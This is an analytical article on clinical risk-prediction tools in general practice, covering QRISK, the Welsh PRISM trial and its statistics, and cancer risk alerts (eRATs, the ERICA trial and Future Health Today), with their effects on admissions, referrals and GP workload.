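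Typing patient data into the website also causes errors, so the website may not be safer than GP software even though it has no code mapping. The people who warned about typing errors gave no measured rate, but a rough comparison is possible. The SystmOne fault affected up to 270,000 patients over about seven years, or nearly 40,000 a year. If practices typed in the data for 8 million scores a year, an error in one of every 200 would affect about as many. The comparison is loose because SystmOne served only some practices and the 8 million figure comes from a later year.

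A typing error affects one patient once, and a colleague who repeats the score next year will probably not make the same mistake, whereas a mapping error affects every patient with the same code, in the same direction, until someone finds it. Mapping errors are also harder to notice. A clinician who types 1,400 for a blood pressure of 140 may well see that something is wrong, but a missing diagnosis just makes the patient look healthier. Once found, a mapping error is easier to correct. TPP could recalculate everyone's score and give each practice a list of those affected, which no one can do for patients whose details were mistyped.

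Website users also have to interpret the questions, because the researchers' definitions are narrower or wider than they sound. In the QRISK3 study, corticosteroid use meant at least two prescriptions, the latest within 28 days before the patient entered the study. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues list psychosis and bipolar disorder as examples of severe mental illness, but 6.8% of women in their data had it, and Beale's notes on the algorithm include moderate and severe depression. A GP who thinks only of psychosis will answer no for many patients who meet the model's definition. However, asking the patient can reveal a family history that nobody coded. NICE warns that embedded scores are less reliable when records are incomplete, which is more likely for vulnerable and underserved patients.

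The website is easier to keep up to date because ClinRisk can update it once for everybody, whereas each embedded copy changes only when its supplier issues a new release. The 2021 NHS Health Check guidance describes the confusion that followed the introduction of QRISK3. A pharmacy might use the new version while the patient's practice used the old one, or the reverse. Staff outside the practice could also run QRISK3 without information on the newly added conditions and give the patient a "limited" score. The limited score had no separate code, and once the information reached an updated practice system, the software would calculate a full score that might be different.

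A major weakness of the website is that it does not send results to the patient's record automatically. Someone must copy the result in, and the record may then hold a percentage without the 22 answers that produced it. Embedded tools save the score, but the saved information can still be incomplete. For example, Primary Care IT advises users to copy the details of its blood pressure estimate into their notes because EMIS does not keep them.

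Embedding a risk calculator in GP software also lets a practice rank its patients by estimated risk and start with those at the top, as NICE asks. A practice with 10,000 patients can do this only if software reads the records, rather than staff typing in each patient's details. Practices therefore need an embedded tool for this purpose, and their only choice is whether to use one that has been tested.

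Endeavour's calculation service combines the two approaches. The equation is stored in one place, as on the website, so a correction or new version reaches every connected practice at the same time. But the practice's own software still has to turn codes into answers before sending them. This step went wrong in SystmOne. A supplier would need to repeat the record-based test whenever the code dictionary or the equation changes.

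## PRISM in Wales: a web tool followed by more hospital admissions

PRISM, the Predictive Risk Stratification Model, estimates a patient's chance of an emergency hospital admission within the next year. The Welsh health service hoped general practices would use it to find the patients at greatest risk and give them enough extra care to keep them at home. GPs have no treatment for a high PRISM score equivalent to the statin they can offer for a high QRISK score. In a randomised trial of PRISM, researchers reported that emergency admissions rose slightly after practices received it.

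England had 5.3 million emergency admissions in 2012–13, costing about £12.5 billion, according to *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018), the main paper on the trial. These admissions are an obvious target for risk prediction because about half came from 5% of the population. An estimated one in five was avoidable.

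### What practices received

The NHS Wales Informatics Service developed PRISM using the anonymised records of 300,000 people, a tenth of the Welsh population. The model uses the 37 variables that best predicted admission, drawn from hospital and GP records and an index of how deprived the patient's area is.

The service updated the scores each month, and practice staff could see them on a secure website. The website sorted each practice's patients into four groups: the 0.5% with the highest scores, the next 4.5%, the next 15% and the remaining 80%. Because it ranked patients only against others at the same practice, a patient with a 40% risk could be in the top group at one practice and the second group at another.

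Practices also got a 25-page handbook, a help desk and support from two local GPs, known as champions, who gave the training. The training lasted two hours according to Snooks and colleagues, but one hour according to the longer official report, Snooks (2018). It suggested home visits, appointments initiated by the practice, and team meetings about high-risk patients. Nobody prescribed what practices should do at any given risk score. The health service had also planned to give practices more access to community teams, but this did not happen.

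### A trial with staggered start dates

The trial, PRISMATIC, had a stepped-wedge design, a form of cluster randomised trial in which every practice eventually gets the tool but the starting dates are random. The researchers invited all 77 practices in one south Wales health board, and 32 volunteered. All 32 began without PRISM. The researchers divided them into 11 groups and activated the tool for one group after another over about a year. During that year they could compare practices that had PRISM with practices still waiting for it, and each practice with itself before PRISM.

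This design suits a tool that a health service intends to give everyone. Its weakness is that the period with the tool always comes after the period without it, so other changes over time can look like effects of the tool unless the statistical model adjusts for them. The order was also not fully random, because the two champions' own practices went first.

The researchers followed 230,099 patients through linked health records from February 2013 to September 2014. They reported that with PRISM, emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency-department visits by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3%. NHS costs rose by £76 per patient per year (95% confidence interval £46 to £106). Death rates did not differ. In the trial's 2013 protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model*, the researchers had planned to calculate the cost of each admission avoided, but they found no avoided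 admissions.

PRISM itself was cheap, at £792 per practice in the first year, or 11p per patient. It was also reasonably accurate, with a c-statistic of 0.749 in the 51,600 patients whose records could be used to test it, about the same as similar models. It underestimated risk for patients with high scores and overestimated it for those with the lowest, but this matters little to a practice working down a ranked list.

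In questionnaires from 1,403 patients, satisfaction was slightly lower with PRISM and physical health was slightly better. The improvement in physical health is hard to trust because, before PRISM, patients at the lowest risk of admission reported worse physical health than those at the highest risk. A measure combining physical and mental health showed no difference.

### How 260 logins could affect 230,000 people

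Across the 32 practices, 58 staff registered to use PRISM and logged in 260 times, about eight times per practice. Logins understate use, because most practices printed lists of patients and worked from those. Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021) interviewed GPs and practice managers at 18 of the practices for *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*. Most had applied PRISM to fewer than 0.5% of their patients, and only for a few weeks.

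They did so mainly because the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a scheme that pays UK practices for meeting targets, offered Welsh practices money in 2013/14 for three tasks. Practices had to list the 5% of patients most likely to have an unplanned admission, write management plans for up to a tenth of those, and hold at least four meetings a year about them. One GP described PRISM as "a useful tool to achieve points". At the end of the trial, only two practices told the researchers they were still using it.

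The payment also complicates the comparison. Practices in the trial received the money throughout, but they did not have to identify or review anyone until they received PRISM. The trial therefore compared practices that had both the tool and a duty to review patients against practices that had neither. Snooks concedes that the two effects cannot be separated, but argues that this reflects normal practice in the UK, where such tools usually come with payments. That is a fair defence of the trial as a test of the policy, but to isolate the effect of the score, some practices would have had to review patients chosen without it.

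Even the combined effect is hard to explain by the amount of activity. An average practice in the trial had about 7,200 patients, so 0.5% is 36 people. An extra £76 for each of the 7,200 comes to nearly £550,000 a year. If the reviews had caused all of this directly, each of the 36 patients would have cost an extra £15,000 a year, nearly double what patients in the top group already cost. The measured increase in that group was £908 per patient, which could easily have been due to chance. Multiplying the increase in each group by its number of patients puts about 60% of the extra cost among the 80% of patients at lowest risk, whom practices had little reason to look up.

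Evans and colleagues point out that in such a large trial, small changes at each practice can add up to a statistically significant increase. This explains how researchers could detect a small effect, but not how reviewing a few dozen people would raise costs among thousands of others. They suggest that GPs busy with high-risk patients may have had less time for everyone else, but a few weeks of reviews seem unlikely to have taken enough time from other patients to explain the increase.

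### Why the two analyses disagree

Snooks and colleagues analysed emergency admissions both as a yearly rate and as ln(1 + y), where y is a patient's admissions per year. Most people have no emergency admissions and a few have many, and taking logarithms stops those few from dominating the average. Going from no admissions to one adds 0.69 to the logarithmic measure, while going from ten to eleven adds 0.09.

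| Patients, by risk score | Admissions per person per year before PRISM | Change in ordinary rate | Change in log measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 80% | 0.06 | +0.002 | +0.006 |
| Next 15% | 0.29 | +0.053 | +0.026 |
| Next 4.5% | 1.07 | −0.035 | +0.061 |
| Top 0.5% | 3.48 | −0.063 | +0.110 |
| Everyone | 0.16 | +0.005 | +0.011 |

The published percentages match the log measure, in which a change of 0.011 becomes 1%. In the ordinary rate, emergency admissions rose by about 3%, the figure that NIHR, the funder, uses in its summary of the trial. Time in hospital rose by 3% on the log measure but fell by about 1% on the ordinary one.

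In the two highest-risk groups, the ordinary admission rate fell while the log measure rose. This can happen when fewer admissions are spread across more patients. Suppose one of ten patients has 20 admissions in a year and the others have none. The next year, that patient has ten, four of the others have one each, and the remaining five have none. Total admissions fall from 20 to 14, but the average of the log measure rises from 0.30 to 0.52.

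NIHR's summary may support this explanation less than it appears to, because the periods with PRISM seem to have been longer, and patients are more likely to be admitted at least once in a longer period. In the top group, 55.4% of patients had at least one emergency admission in the period with PRISM, compared with 44.7% in the period without it. Among all patients, the shares were 7.1% and 4.7%. But yearly admission rates were nearly the same, and about twice as many patients left their practices during the periods with PRISM (15,676 against 8,034). Averages of about 12 months with PRISM and eight without would fit both the 20-month study and the shares for all patients.

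Unequal periods also distort the log measure, even after each patient's admissions are converted to a yearly rate. If 1,000 patients have 150 admissions a year, each in a different person, then 100 of them are admitted once over eight months. Each of those 100 counts as having 1.5 admissions a year, and the log measure averages 0.092 across all 1,000 patients. Over 12 months, 150 are admitted once, each counts as having one admission a year, and the average is 0.104. The admission rate is the same, but the log measure has risen by 0.012, slightly more than the 0.011 in the trial.

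A similar calculation, using each group's admission rate before PRISM and assuming that admissions occur at random, gives increases of about 0.005, 0.020 and 0.050 in the three lower-risk groups. The trial reported 0.006, 0.026 and 0.061. Snooks and colleagues say they adjusted for the length of each period. If they did more than convert admissions to yearly rates, the distortion may be smaller, but the covariates they list for this analysis do not include period length. Much of the reported rise could therefore come from how the trial calculated it.

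The ordinary rates have a different problem. The researchers grouped patients by their risk scores at the start of the study and kept them in those groups. People often score high because they have recently been very ill, and many then recover, while some people with low scores fall ill. Admissions would therefore tend to fall in the top groups and rise in the lower ones even without PRISM, which is the pattern in the table. The researchers adjusted for general trends over time, but this may not fully remove opposite changes in different groups.

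The precision of the results is also doubtful. The confidence interval for the log change in admissions is 0.010 to 0.013, which is very narrow for a trial that randomised 11 groups of practices. The statistical model allowed practices to differ in their usual level of admissions but, as described, not in how that level changed over time, as it might if a partner retired or a nearby hospital reorganised its wards.

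The trial therefore gives no convincing sign that PRISM reduced emergency admissions, and only weak evidence that it increased them.

### What GPs and researchers thought had happened

Snooks and colleagues treat the increase as real. They hypothesise that PRISM and the payment together alerted GPs to unmet needs and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. One GP, for example, told Evans and colleagues that the practice had called in some high-risk patients to write care plans, and then admitted them "because we'd seen them and they looked unwell".

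If this happened often, even an accurate score could do harm. The score correctly identifies a frail patient, and the GP looks more closely and finds a problem that only a hospital can deal with. An emergency admission exposes the patient to infection and often leaves them less independent. It may also get something serious treated in time, so an extra admission is not necessarily harmful, and the trial could not show which of the extra admissions patients needed.

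The interviews support part of this account. Most interviewees said PRISM had made them more aware of high-risk patients, especially when an unexpected name came up. Some practices added pop-up warnings to these patients' records so that receptionists would offer them early appointments. Others changed medicines, taught patients to spot warning signs or gave them emergency drug packs for weekends. But practices often had little else to offer. One GP reported almost no response from district nurses, and many interviewees said community health and social services could not support the patients they had reviewed.

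Most interviewees nevertheless doubted that PRISM had affected admissions in either direction. One estimated that GPs at the practice sent at most about one emergency case a week to hospital. Two GPs who had concentrated on frequent visitors to emergency departments said those patients' visits had fallen. These are impressions, and a GP would hardly notice a change of 1% or 3%.

Evans and colleagues also suggest that patients who received extra attention became more worried about their health and sought emergency care themselves. The scores probably alarmed few patients directly, because GPs generally didn't share them, to avoid causing worry.

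Several GPs thought the payment had led them to focus on the wrong patients. Practices already knew most of the patients at the very top of the list, who were often receiving all the help available. These GPs expected to achieve more with patients at medium risk, whose decline they might still prevent. Some early users had begun to look at these patients, but the trial did not test this approach separately.

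### England's £480 million and the evidence behind it

While the Welsh researchers were still collecting data, NHS England began paying practices across England to keep a register of patients at high risk of unplanned admission and to manage their care. It committed £480 million to the scheme over 2014–17, and more than 95% of practices took part. The money was for the register and care management rather than for software, but most practices used a risk tool to choose the patients. The planned national evaluation never took place.

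A 2014 review cited by Snooks counted 27 models for predicting emergency admissions. One of the better-known tools is QAdmissions, from the company that owns QRISK. Studies of the models' accuracy were much more common than studies of their effects. The PRISMATIC team's review found 11 studies of such tools in use, and none compared care with and without the risk score. The randomised trials among them used the score to select patients for both arms, so they could test only the care that followed.

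The evidence on that care was not encouraging either. A 2015 review of 36 studies of case management, in which a named professional plans and coordinates a patient's care, found no significant effect on costs, deaths or use of services, although patients were slightly more satisfied. Snooks notes that only four of the studies had chosen patients with a risk model based on routine data. Those four studies had favourable results, but none was from the UK. England therefore had some reason to try the approach, but very little evidence to support a national programme.

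*Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* (Kingston, Snooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Wales, by contrast, the planned national roll-out stopped because of the trial, saving an estimated £220 million a year. That figure is roughly the trial's extra cost per patient (given as £72) multiplied by the population of Wales. The saving itself was not measured, and the estimate depends on PRISM having caused the whole increase in cost.

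Risk prediction tools have spread elsewhere in the UK, and *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* (Snooks, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than two-thirds of practices in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland have access to at least one. In December 2023 NHS England announced a newer, AI-based tool for the South West.

### PRISMATIC 2

The same core team designed PRISMATIC 2 to test whether the Welsh result also held in England. The study is observational because it is too late to randomise practices that already have the tools. Its main analysis covers just over 200 local health areas from 2010 to 2021. For each area, the researchers compare trends in emergency admissions, hospital days, deaths and costs before and after NHS England approved a risk tool for use there.

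Another part of the study tests whether GPs became more willing to send patients to hospital. If they did, the patients they sent after approval should be less ill, on average, than those they sent before. The study uses individual patient records from practices in about 30 areas that gained approval in May or June 2014, covering the two years before and the two years after. The comparison practices are in areas that gained approval after June 2016 or not at all. This comparison could help separate the effect of the tools from the effect of payments, a problem PRISMATIC left open. England's payment scheme also began in 2014, but it was national, so practices in the comparison areas could receive the money without having an approved tool.

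The researchers also planned to interview roughly 48 GPs and other staff, and to ask roughly 32 patients how they would react to hearing their own score. Patients' views were missing from nearly all the earlier research.

The main weakness of the design is that an approval date shows when practices in an area could use a tool, not whether they did. PRISMATIC found that access could lead to as few as eight logins per practice. If use in England was similar, a real effect on the reviewed patients could be too small to detect in the figures for a whole area.

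PRIME Centre Wales' project page, *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, lists a grant of £828,912, about £1 for every £580 committed to the English scheme. The page gives the study's dates as August 2022 to July 2025 and its outputs as "To follow". No results appear to have been published by December 2026.

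## Cancer risk alerts in British and Australian general practice

Electronic risk assessment tools (eRATs) for cancer run inside the GP's record system, so GPs do not have to log in to a separate website. A pop-up appears when a patient's recorded symptoms and blood tests suggest at least a 2% chance of one of six cancers. In the Welsh trial, practice staff had to log in to a website to see a PRISM score, and few did so often. An eRAT estimates the chance that a patient already has cancer, whereas QRISK and PRISM predict future events.

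Researchers have tested eRATs in a large English trial called ERICA, but no main results appear to have been published by December 2026. An Australian trial of Future Health Today, a simpler system that flags abnormal blood tests, found no clear improvement in follow-up.

### From mouse mat to pop-up

The eRATs are based on studies of GP records in which Willie Hamilton, a professor at the University of Exeter, and his colleagues worked out how often patients with a given symptom turned out to have a given cancer. Hamilton, Mounce and colleagues (2023), in *Protocol for a pragmatic cluster randomised controlled trial assessing the clinical effectiveness*, give the example of lung cancer in people aged 40 or over. Someone who coughs up blood has a 2.4% chance of having it. This rises to 9.2% if they have also lost weight, and to 17% if they come back coughing up blood a second time. GPs first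 got these figures on paper, calendars and mouse mats, and NICE drew on them for its guideline on cancer referral.

Every day, the electronic version searches the past 12 months of coded symptoms and laboratory results for each patient aged 40 or over. For each cancer, it calculates a score equal to the positive predictive value (PPV) of the features it finds. When a GP registered to use the tool opens the patient's record, a pop-up appears if the score for any one cancer is 2% or more. The risks are not added together, so a patient with a 1.5% risk of each of two cancers would not trigger an alert.

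NICE's threshold for urgent referral is 3%. The ERICA team set the alert lower to give GPs a chance to ask about other symptoms first. A patient whose record shows only coughing up blood would score 2.4%. If the GP asks about weight loss and the patient reports some, the GP can add it in the tool's symptom checker, and the score rises to 9.2%. If the alert were set at 3%, no pop-up would have prompted the GP to ask. The GP still decides whether to wait, order a test or refer.

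The team chose lung, colorectal, oesophago-gastric, kidney, bladder and ovarian cancer, which together make up about half of new cancers. All six are fairly common and often curable even after symptoms appear, and many patients first reach hospital as emergencies. The team left pancreatic cancer out of the trial, although an eRAT exists for it, because earlier diagnosis from symptoms was very unlikely to improve survival.

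### What 1,000 alerts contain

If 1,000 patients each have a risk of exactly 2%, 20 have the cancer and 980 do not. Some alerts are for patients with much higher scores, so an accurate tool should find more than 20 cases per 1,000 alerts. It may find fewer if its scores overestimate risk in the patients it is used on.

In *Decision support tools for pancreatic cancer detection*, Schrader, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) tested the pancreatic eRAT and QCancer on the records of 185,937 Australian patients with relevant symptoms. QCancer is a set of regression models from the team that developed QRISK. It gave 3,732 patients a risk above 2%, but only 30 of them (0.8%) were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within a year. The eRAT did better, although the researchers used a lower threshold of 1.5% for it.

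| PPV | Patients with the cancer per 1,000 flagged | Patients without it | Flagged patients per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, NICE's referral threshold | 30 | 970 | 33 |
| 2%, the ERICA alert threshold | 20 | 980 | 50 |
| 1.37%, pancreatic eRAT in Australia | 14 | 986 | 73 |
| 0.8%, QCancer for pancreatic cancer in Australia | 8 | 992 | 124 |

The Australian figures may not apply to the six ERICA cancers or to British records. Schrader and colleagues could use only the main reasons recorded for each visit, and they had to give every patient a standard body mass index and level of deprivation. Still, the result shows that a 2% threshold does not guarantee that 2% of flagged patients have cancer.

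The tools also missed many cases. The eRAT flagged 43% of the patients with pancreatic cancer, and QCancer flagged 14%. Of the 518 patients with the disease, 194 had no relevant symptom recorded in the year before diagnosis, so a tool that relied on those symptoms could not have flagged them that year.

In practice, 1,000 alerts involve fewer than 1,000 patients. A coded symptom stays in the eRAT calculation for a year, so the same patient can trigger an alert several times. One patient can also trigger alerts for more than one cancer.

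### ERICA: looking for one extra early diagnosis per practice

ERICA is a cluster randomised trial in English practices that use SystmOne or EMIS. Half the practices received the eRATs and the other half continued with usual care. The researchers randomised practices rather than individual GPs because GPs in the same practice would influence one another. At least half the GPs in each practice had to agree to use the tools. Patients did not give individual consent, since the researchers regarded the alerts as an extension of tools GPs already had.

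The main outcome is the share of patients with one of the six cancers who are diagnosed at stage 1 or 2, when a cure is more likely. Nationally the share was about 35%. The team designed the trial to detect a rise of 4.8 percentage points. Over two years, an average practice would have about 23 patients with one of these cancers and a recorded stage, so that rise would mean roughly one extra early diagnosis per practice.

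This is why the trial had to be so large. If the team could have randomised patients individually, it would have needed 2,049 in each arm. But patients at the same practice tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient from that practice adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample by a design effect:

**Design effect = 1 + [(1 + CV²) × m − 1] × ICC**

Here m is the average number of patients per practice (23), CV measures how much that number varies (0.7), and ICC measures how similar patients within a practice are (0.05). The result is 2.66, which raises the requirement to about 5,500 patients per arm, or 478 practices in all. The team aimed for 530 practices to allow for closures and mergers. According to Skyline's *ERICA Study Powerpoint*, a presentation on the website of the platform that delivers the eRATs, 477 practices took part.

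Hamilton and colleagues call the 4.8-point target "quite large". They say that a much smaller improvement would still be valuable but that detecting it would take an impossibly large trial. A statistically non-significant result in ERICA may therefore not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

The comparison may also understate the tools' effect. The two-year period began in April 2022, but the eRATs worked in SystmOne before they worked in EMIS, so some EMIS practices probably had them for less time. Control practices could still use the printed versions, and national policy was encouraging every practice to diagnose cancer earlier.

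The secondary outcomes include survival at 30 days and one year, emergency diagnoses, and the share of urgent referrals that lead to a cancer diagnosis. The team will also count scans and endoscopies, because routine data do not directly record harm from unnecessary tests. Another comparison covers six cancers that have no eRAT in the trial, such as breast and prostate cancer, in case the alerts make GPs more watchful for cancer in general.

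ISRCTN's *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), the trial's public registry entry, gives October 2024 as the trial's completion date. The team planned to publish in October 2023 but moved the date three times, finally to December 2025. The entry lists no results. In October 2026, Gary Abel, one of the investigators, wrote in *Cancer diagnosis and detection theme blog* (2026) that the Exeter group was still trialling the tools in GP record systems. He gave no findings.

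Earlier evidence is limited. Hamilton and colleagues report that the printed tools increased investigation for cancer, but they did not show whether patients were diagnosed at an earlier stage or lived longer. Problems with installation and regulation severely restricted use of the oesophago-gastric eRAT in a feasibility trial.

### Future Health Today: a prompt about tests the GP had already ordered

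Future Health Today avoids one weakness of the eRATs, their dependence on GPs coding symptoms. Its cancer module looks for three kinds of abnormal blood result: anaemia or iron deficiency, a high platelet count, and raised prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a marker that can indicate prostate cancer. It combines these with the patient's age, sex and cancer history. Rules based on guidelines then recommend a next step, such as repeating the test. The GP sees this recommendation but no percentage risk. The rules run every night, and staff can use a web page to list the patients who need follow-up.

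University of Melbourne researchers, who had helped develop the software, tested it in Victoria and Tasmania from October 2021 to September 2022. They randomised 44 practices and analysed 40. Control practices received the software's kidney disease module, so both groups had a new tool and support in using it. The researchers also offered practices with the cancer module online teaching and regular reports comparing those practices with one another.

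The module's rules identified 7,555 patients across the two arms. After 12 months, 76.0% of patients in the intervention practices had received the recommended follow-up, compared with 70.0% in the control practices. Allowing for differences between practices reduces the estimated gap to 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 7.9), which is compatible with a small harm, no effect or a moderate benefit. The trial also found no clear effect on cancer diagnoses, the time to a first investigation or costs.

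The researchers' main explanation is that follow-up was already too good to improve much, a ceiling effect. They had expected 30% of control patients to receive it and designed the trial to detect a rise of 20 percentage points. Because 70% already received it, a rise of that size would have meant reaching 90%. The practices that volunteered may have been unusually interested in improving their care, which would help explain the high starting point.

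This can only be part of the explanation, because 1,153 patients in the control practices still had no recorded follow-up. Some may have had a referral that appeared only in free text, which the researchers could not extract, but there was probably still room for improvement. The practices also did not make full use of what they were offered, and only three to nine people attended each teaching session. The trial took place during the pandemic, when Victoria spent more than 260 days in lockdown and GPs were busy giving vaccinations.

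A prompt about a blood test is also less informative to a GP than it may seem, because somebody at the practice has usually ordered the test and received the result. The software helps only if that person overlooked the result or did not know what to do next. *Pancreatic Cancer Risk Assessment Tools in Primary Care*, a systematic review by Claridge, Cooke and colleagues (2025), summarises interviews with ten GPs and seven nurses who had used the module. They found it simple and efficient, but said it sometimes recommended things they had already done.

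### When GPs look at a score

QCancer is available as a website, and some EMIS practices have a built-in copy that stays inactive until somebody switches it on. Either way, the GP has to decide to open the tool, which means already suspecting cancer strongly enough to want a risk estimate. QCancer can then help the GP decide whether to refer the patient, but it cannot help a GP who has not thought of cancer.

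Much of the research on QCancer comes from demonstrations. In *Barriers and facilitators to implementing a cancer risk assessment tool (QCancer)* (Akanuwe, Black and colleagues, 2021), researchers showed an example of the tool to 17 practitioners and 19 service users in Lincolnshire and asked what they thought. According to Claridge and colleagues' summary, participants thought it could reduce unnecessary referrals but could also increase them. Both are plausible, because a GP who was about to refer may decide not to after seeing a low score, and a GP who was not may refer after seeing a high one. The overall effect depends on which happens more often, and a demonstration cannot measure that.

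Claridge and colleagues also describe a study by Chiang's team in which 15 Australian GPs used QCancer with actors playing patients. The GPs thought it could be useful for vague symptoms and for less experienced doctors. They suggested that it should first show advice on what to do, and then show the percentage only if the doctor wanted it.

An electronic risk assessment tool (eRAT) alerts the GP automatically. Burns, Fletcher and colleagues interviewed 18 GPs from practices that had the tools in the ERICA trial (*Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, 2025). One said the alerts catch things "that you miss, because you're thinking about so many other things". Others expected them to be most useful for doctors who trained before NICE's 2015 guideline, and in practices where patients rarely see the same GP twice.

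The GPs interviewed were probably more interested in the alerts than most. The researchers invited 70 GPs and interviewed 18, half of whom came from practices with high rates of urgent referral. GPs who had stopped paying attention to the alerts would have had little reason to volunteer.

### Reasons for overriding an alert

GPs told Burns and colleagues that they often dismissed an alert because they had already acted on it. The patient might be waiting for a scan or have had one that found nothing. This happens because the tool relies on coded symptoms, and GPs tend to code the ones they think are important. One GP said that by the time they had coded such a symptom, "I'm actually already working towards that diagnosis". Symptoms that seem minor may never be coded at all. Another GP said of diarrhoea, "There's no way on God's earth we are coding that regularly." The tool is therefore likely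 to flag patients whose GP already suspects cancer and to miss some whose GP does not.

GPs also dismissed alerts when they had another explanation for the symptoms. This can be sound reasoning, because evidence for one diagnosis usually makes the others less likely, but it is easy to give the explanation too much weight. The eRAT's figure is based on all patients with those symptoms, most of whom had some other cause for them. A patient with a plausible harmless explanation is therefore typical of the group with a 2% risk, and the explanation may lower that patient's risk only a little. A test result that confirms the other diagnosis is a better reason to override the alert.

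GPs get little feedback that would help them judge when to override an alert. At a PPV of 2%, a GP who dismissed every alert would be right 49 times out of 50. The one missed cancer might not be found for months, and a colleague or a hospital might make the diagnosis. Burns and colleagues similarly note that most patients referred at 3% turn out not to have cancer, so the outcome of any one case is weak evidence of whether the decision was good.

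### Alert fatigue

Some interviewees thought alert fatigue would set in over time. One GP expected that "your resistance to them would gradually go down and down and down". The interviewees had not had the tools for long, and the study did not measure whether they responded to fewer alerts over time.

*Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration* (Fletcher, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives figures on how often the alerts appeared at 13 SystmOne practices, where 60 GPs used the tools. An alert appeared in about one in ten half-day consulting sessions and, by a rough calculation from the practices' averages, in about one in 70 consultations. These counts seem to include sessions held by colleagues who did not use the tools, so the GPs who did would have seen alerts more often. The share of sessions with an alert ranged from 1% at two practices to 37%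 at another.

Most of the alerts may not have reached a GP at a useful moment. The software recorded 6,082 alerts, but only 1,091 consultations had at least one. Some consultations had several, and a few alerts appeared between appointments. Fletcher and colleagues say that a major reason for the gap was that GPs opened records for other tasks on days when they were not seeing patients. A GP who is checking a letter or signing a prescription cannot ask the patient about weight loss, and must either interrupt that work or close the pop-up, which gets them used to ignoring alerts.

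Fletcher and colleagues cite a survey by Sittig's team in which doctors were less likely to respond to alerts when they were running late. More than 84% of the doctors said they were sometimes, mostly or always over 20 minutes behind schedule.

### Automation bias and the missing pop-up

Automation bias is the opposite mistake, accepting a computer's output without checking it. None of these studies measured it directly. Hamilton and colleagues cite an experiment with written cases in which the colorectal tool changed GPs' inclination to refer in 26% of uses. This shows that a score can influence doctors, but it is not enough to distinguish automation bias from good use of new information. To tell them apart, researchers would need to include some scores they knew were wrong and see whether GPs noticed.

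The interviewees talked more about resisting the tools than about following them. Some felt that the alerts threatened their clinical judgement, and one worried about medicine turning into "computer says yes, computer says no". A GP who values independence may be less prone to automation bias, although people do not always notice when a number has influenced them. Less experienced clinicians are expected to benefit most from the tools, according to several studies in Claridge and colleagues' review, but they also have less experience to draw on when challenging a score.

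A GP who gets used to the tool may feel reassured when no alert appears, but the patient may be at low risk or the symptoms may not have been coded. The GP can find out which only by asking the patient about symptoms and entering the answers in the symptom checker.

### Fear of blame

GPs in the interviews described the eRATs as armour that protected both the patient and themselves. An alert can stop a doctor from missing a cancer and so from facing a complaint. But it can also leave a doctor who wrongly dismisses it in a worse position, because the warning was on the screen. One GP asked "where does the responsibility lie?" and described having to think with "three heads": the computer's, the patient's and the doctor's.

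If one in 50 alerts concerns a patient with cancer, a GP who uses the tool for long enough and overrides most alerts will eventually override a correct one, even if each decision was reasonable on the information available. A GP could avoid this by referring everybody with an alert, but about 98% of those referrals would be for people without the cancer, and they would cause anxiety, take up hospital capacity and sometimes lead to complications. The interviews do not show whether any GP did this. ERICA's figures on referrals and how many lead to a diagnosis should give some indication. A short note of why the GP overrode the alert would help to show that the decision was considered, though the legal position depends on more than that.

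### Telling the patient

An alert can appear before the patient has said anything. A patient who has come about a painful knee may have symptoms recorded months ago that now suggest a 2% risk of bowel cancer. The GP has to decide whether and when to raise this. One interviewee complained that the alerts were yet another thing that "take you away from why the patient has actually come to see you".

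Most of the GPs did not want to give patients the percentage. They thought that many would misunderstand it or worry, and one tried not to get "nailed down too much" by numbers. They preferred to discuss the symptoms that had produced the score. Others felt obliged to share it because, as one put it, "it's their risk". Burns and colleagues suggest that doctors feel this duty less strongly when they have not discussed the assessment with the patient beforehand. Automatic alerts leave no chance for that discussion because the software calculates the score unprompted.

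A GP who refers someone with a 3% risk wants them to take the appointment seriously, but also to know that they are very unlikely to have cancer. Some interviewees thought that the risk figure could make this conversation more open and help doctor and patient share the decision. Akanuwe's team interviewed patients and practitioners about QCancer, and both groups wanted the patient to be involved while the doctor used the tool, to keep trust. The patients also wanted clearer explanations of what the result meant.

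### Four extra minutes

Fletcher and colleagues timed each consultation from when the GP opened the patient's record until they closed it. Consultations with an alert lasted 3.96 minutes longer than those without (95% confidence interval 3.45 to 4.47), after adjustment for factors such as the time of day and whether the GP saw the patient in person. Before adjustment, the difference was 5.85 minutes.

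The alert may not have caused all of this, because patients with possible cancer symptoms would probably need longer appointments anyway. A fair comparison would use similar patients in practices without the tool, but the researchers could not identify them. The study also left out later work, such as arranging tests, reading the results and seeing the patient again.

Whole sessions with an alert were 5.92 minutes longer, but the confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes shorter to 13.4 minutes longer. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence of extra workload over a session, and that the decision to adopt eRATs should depend on whether they improve diagnosis. The second conclusion is sensible, but the first does not show that GPs made up the time. Sessions with an alert had an average of 1.8 consultations with one. At 3.96 extra minutes each, these would add about seven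 minutes to a session, which is close to the estimate of 5.92. The consultations after an alert also did not become noticeably shorter.

Four minutes is within the range of two to five minutes that the researchers had agreed, before the study, would be an important difference in consultation length. The extra time would clearly be worthwhile for a patient whose cancer is found early, but the GP also has to spend it on dozens of other patients.

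### Is the interruption worth it?

The best argument for a pop-up is that GPs may not know they need one. Just under 20% of cancer patients first come to hospital with an emergency complication, and many of them had already told a GP about symptoms. Those symptoms may be spread over several visits to different doctors, and software can put together the whole pattern when no single doctor has seen it.

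Burns and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy more when doctors received them early in the consultation. Once doctors have settled on an explanation, they tend to discount advice that conflicts with it. This supports showing the alert when the record opens, although that is also when it is most likely to distract from what the patient wants to discuss.

Most of the objections are to alerts that come at the wrong time or repeat what the GP already knows. Designers could address some of these by having the software hold back an alert when the record shows a recent referral for the same cancer, or when the GP is not seeing the patient. But the earlier referral may have been for a different problem, and an alert held until the next appointment may be delayed for months. However well the software is designed, most people with a 2% risk will not have cancer.

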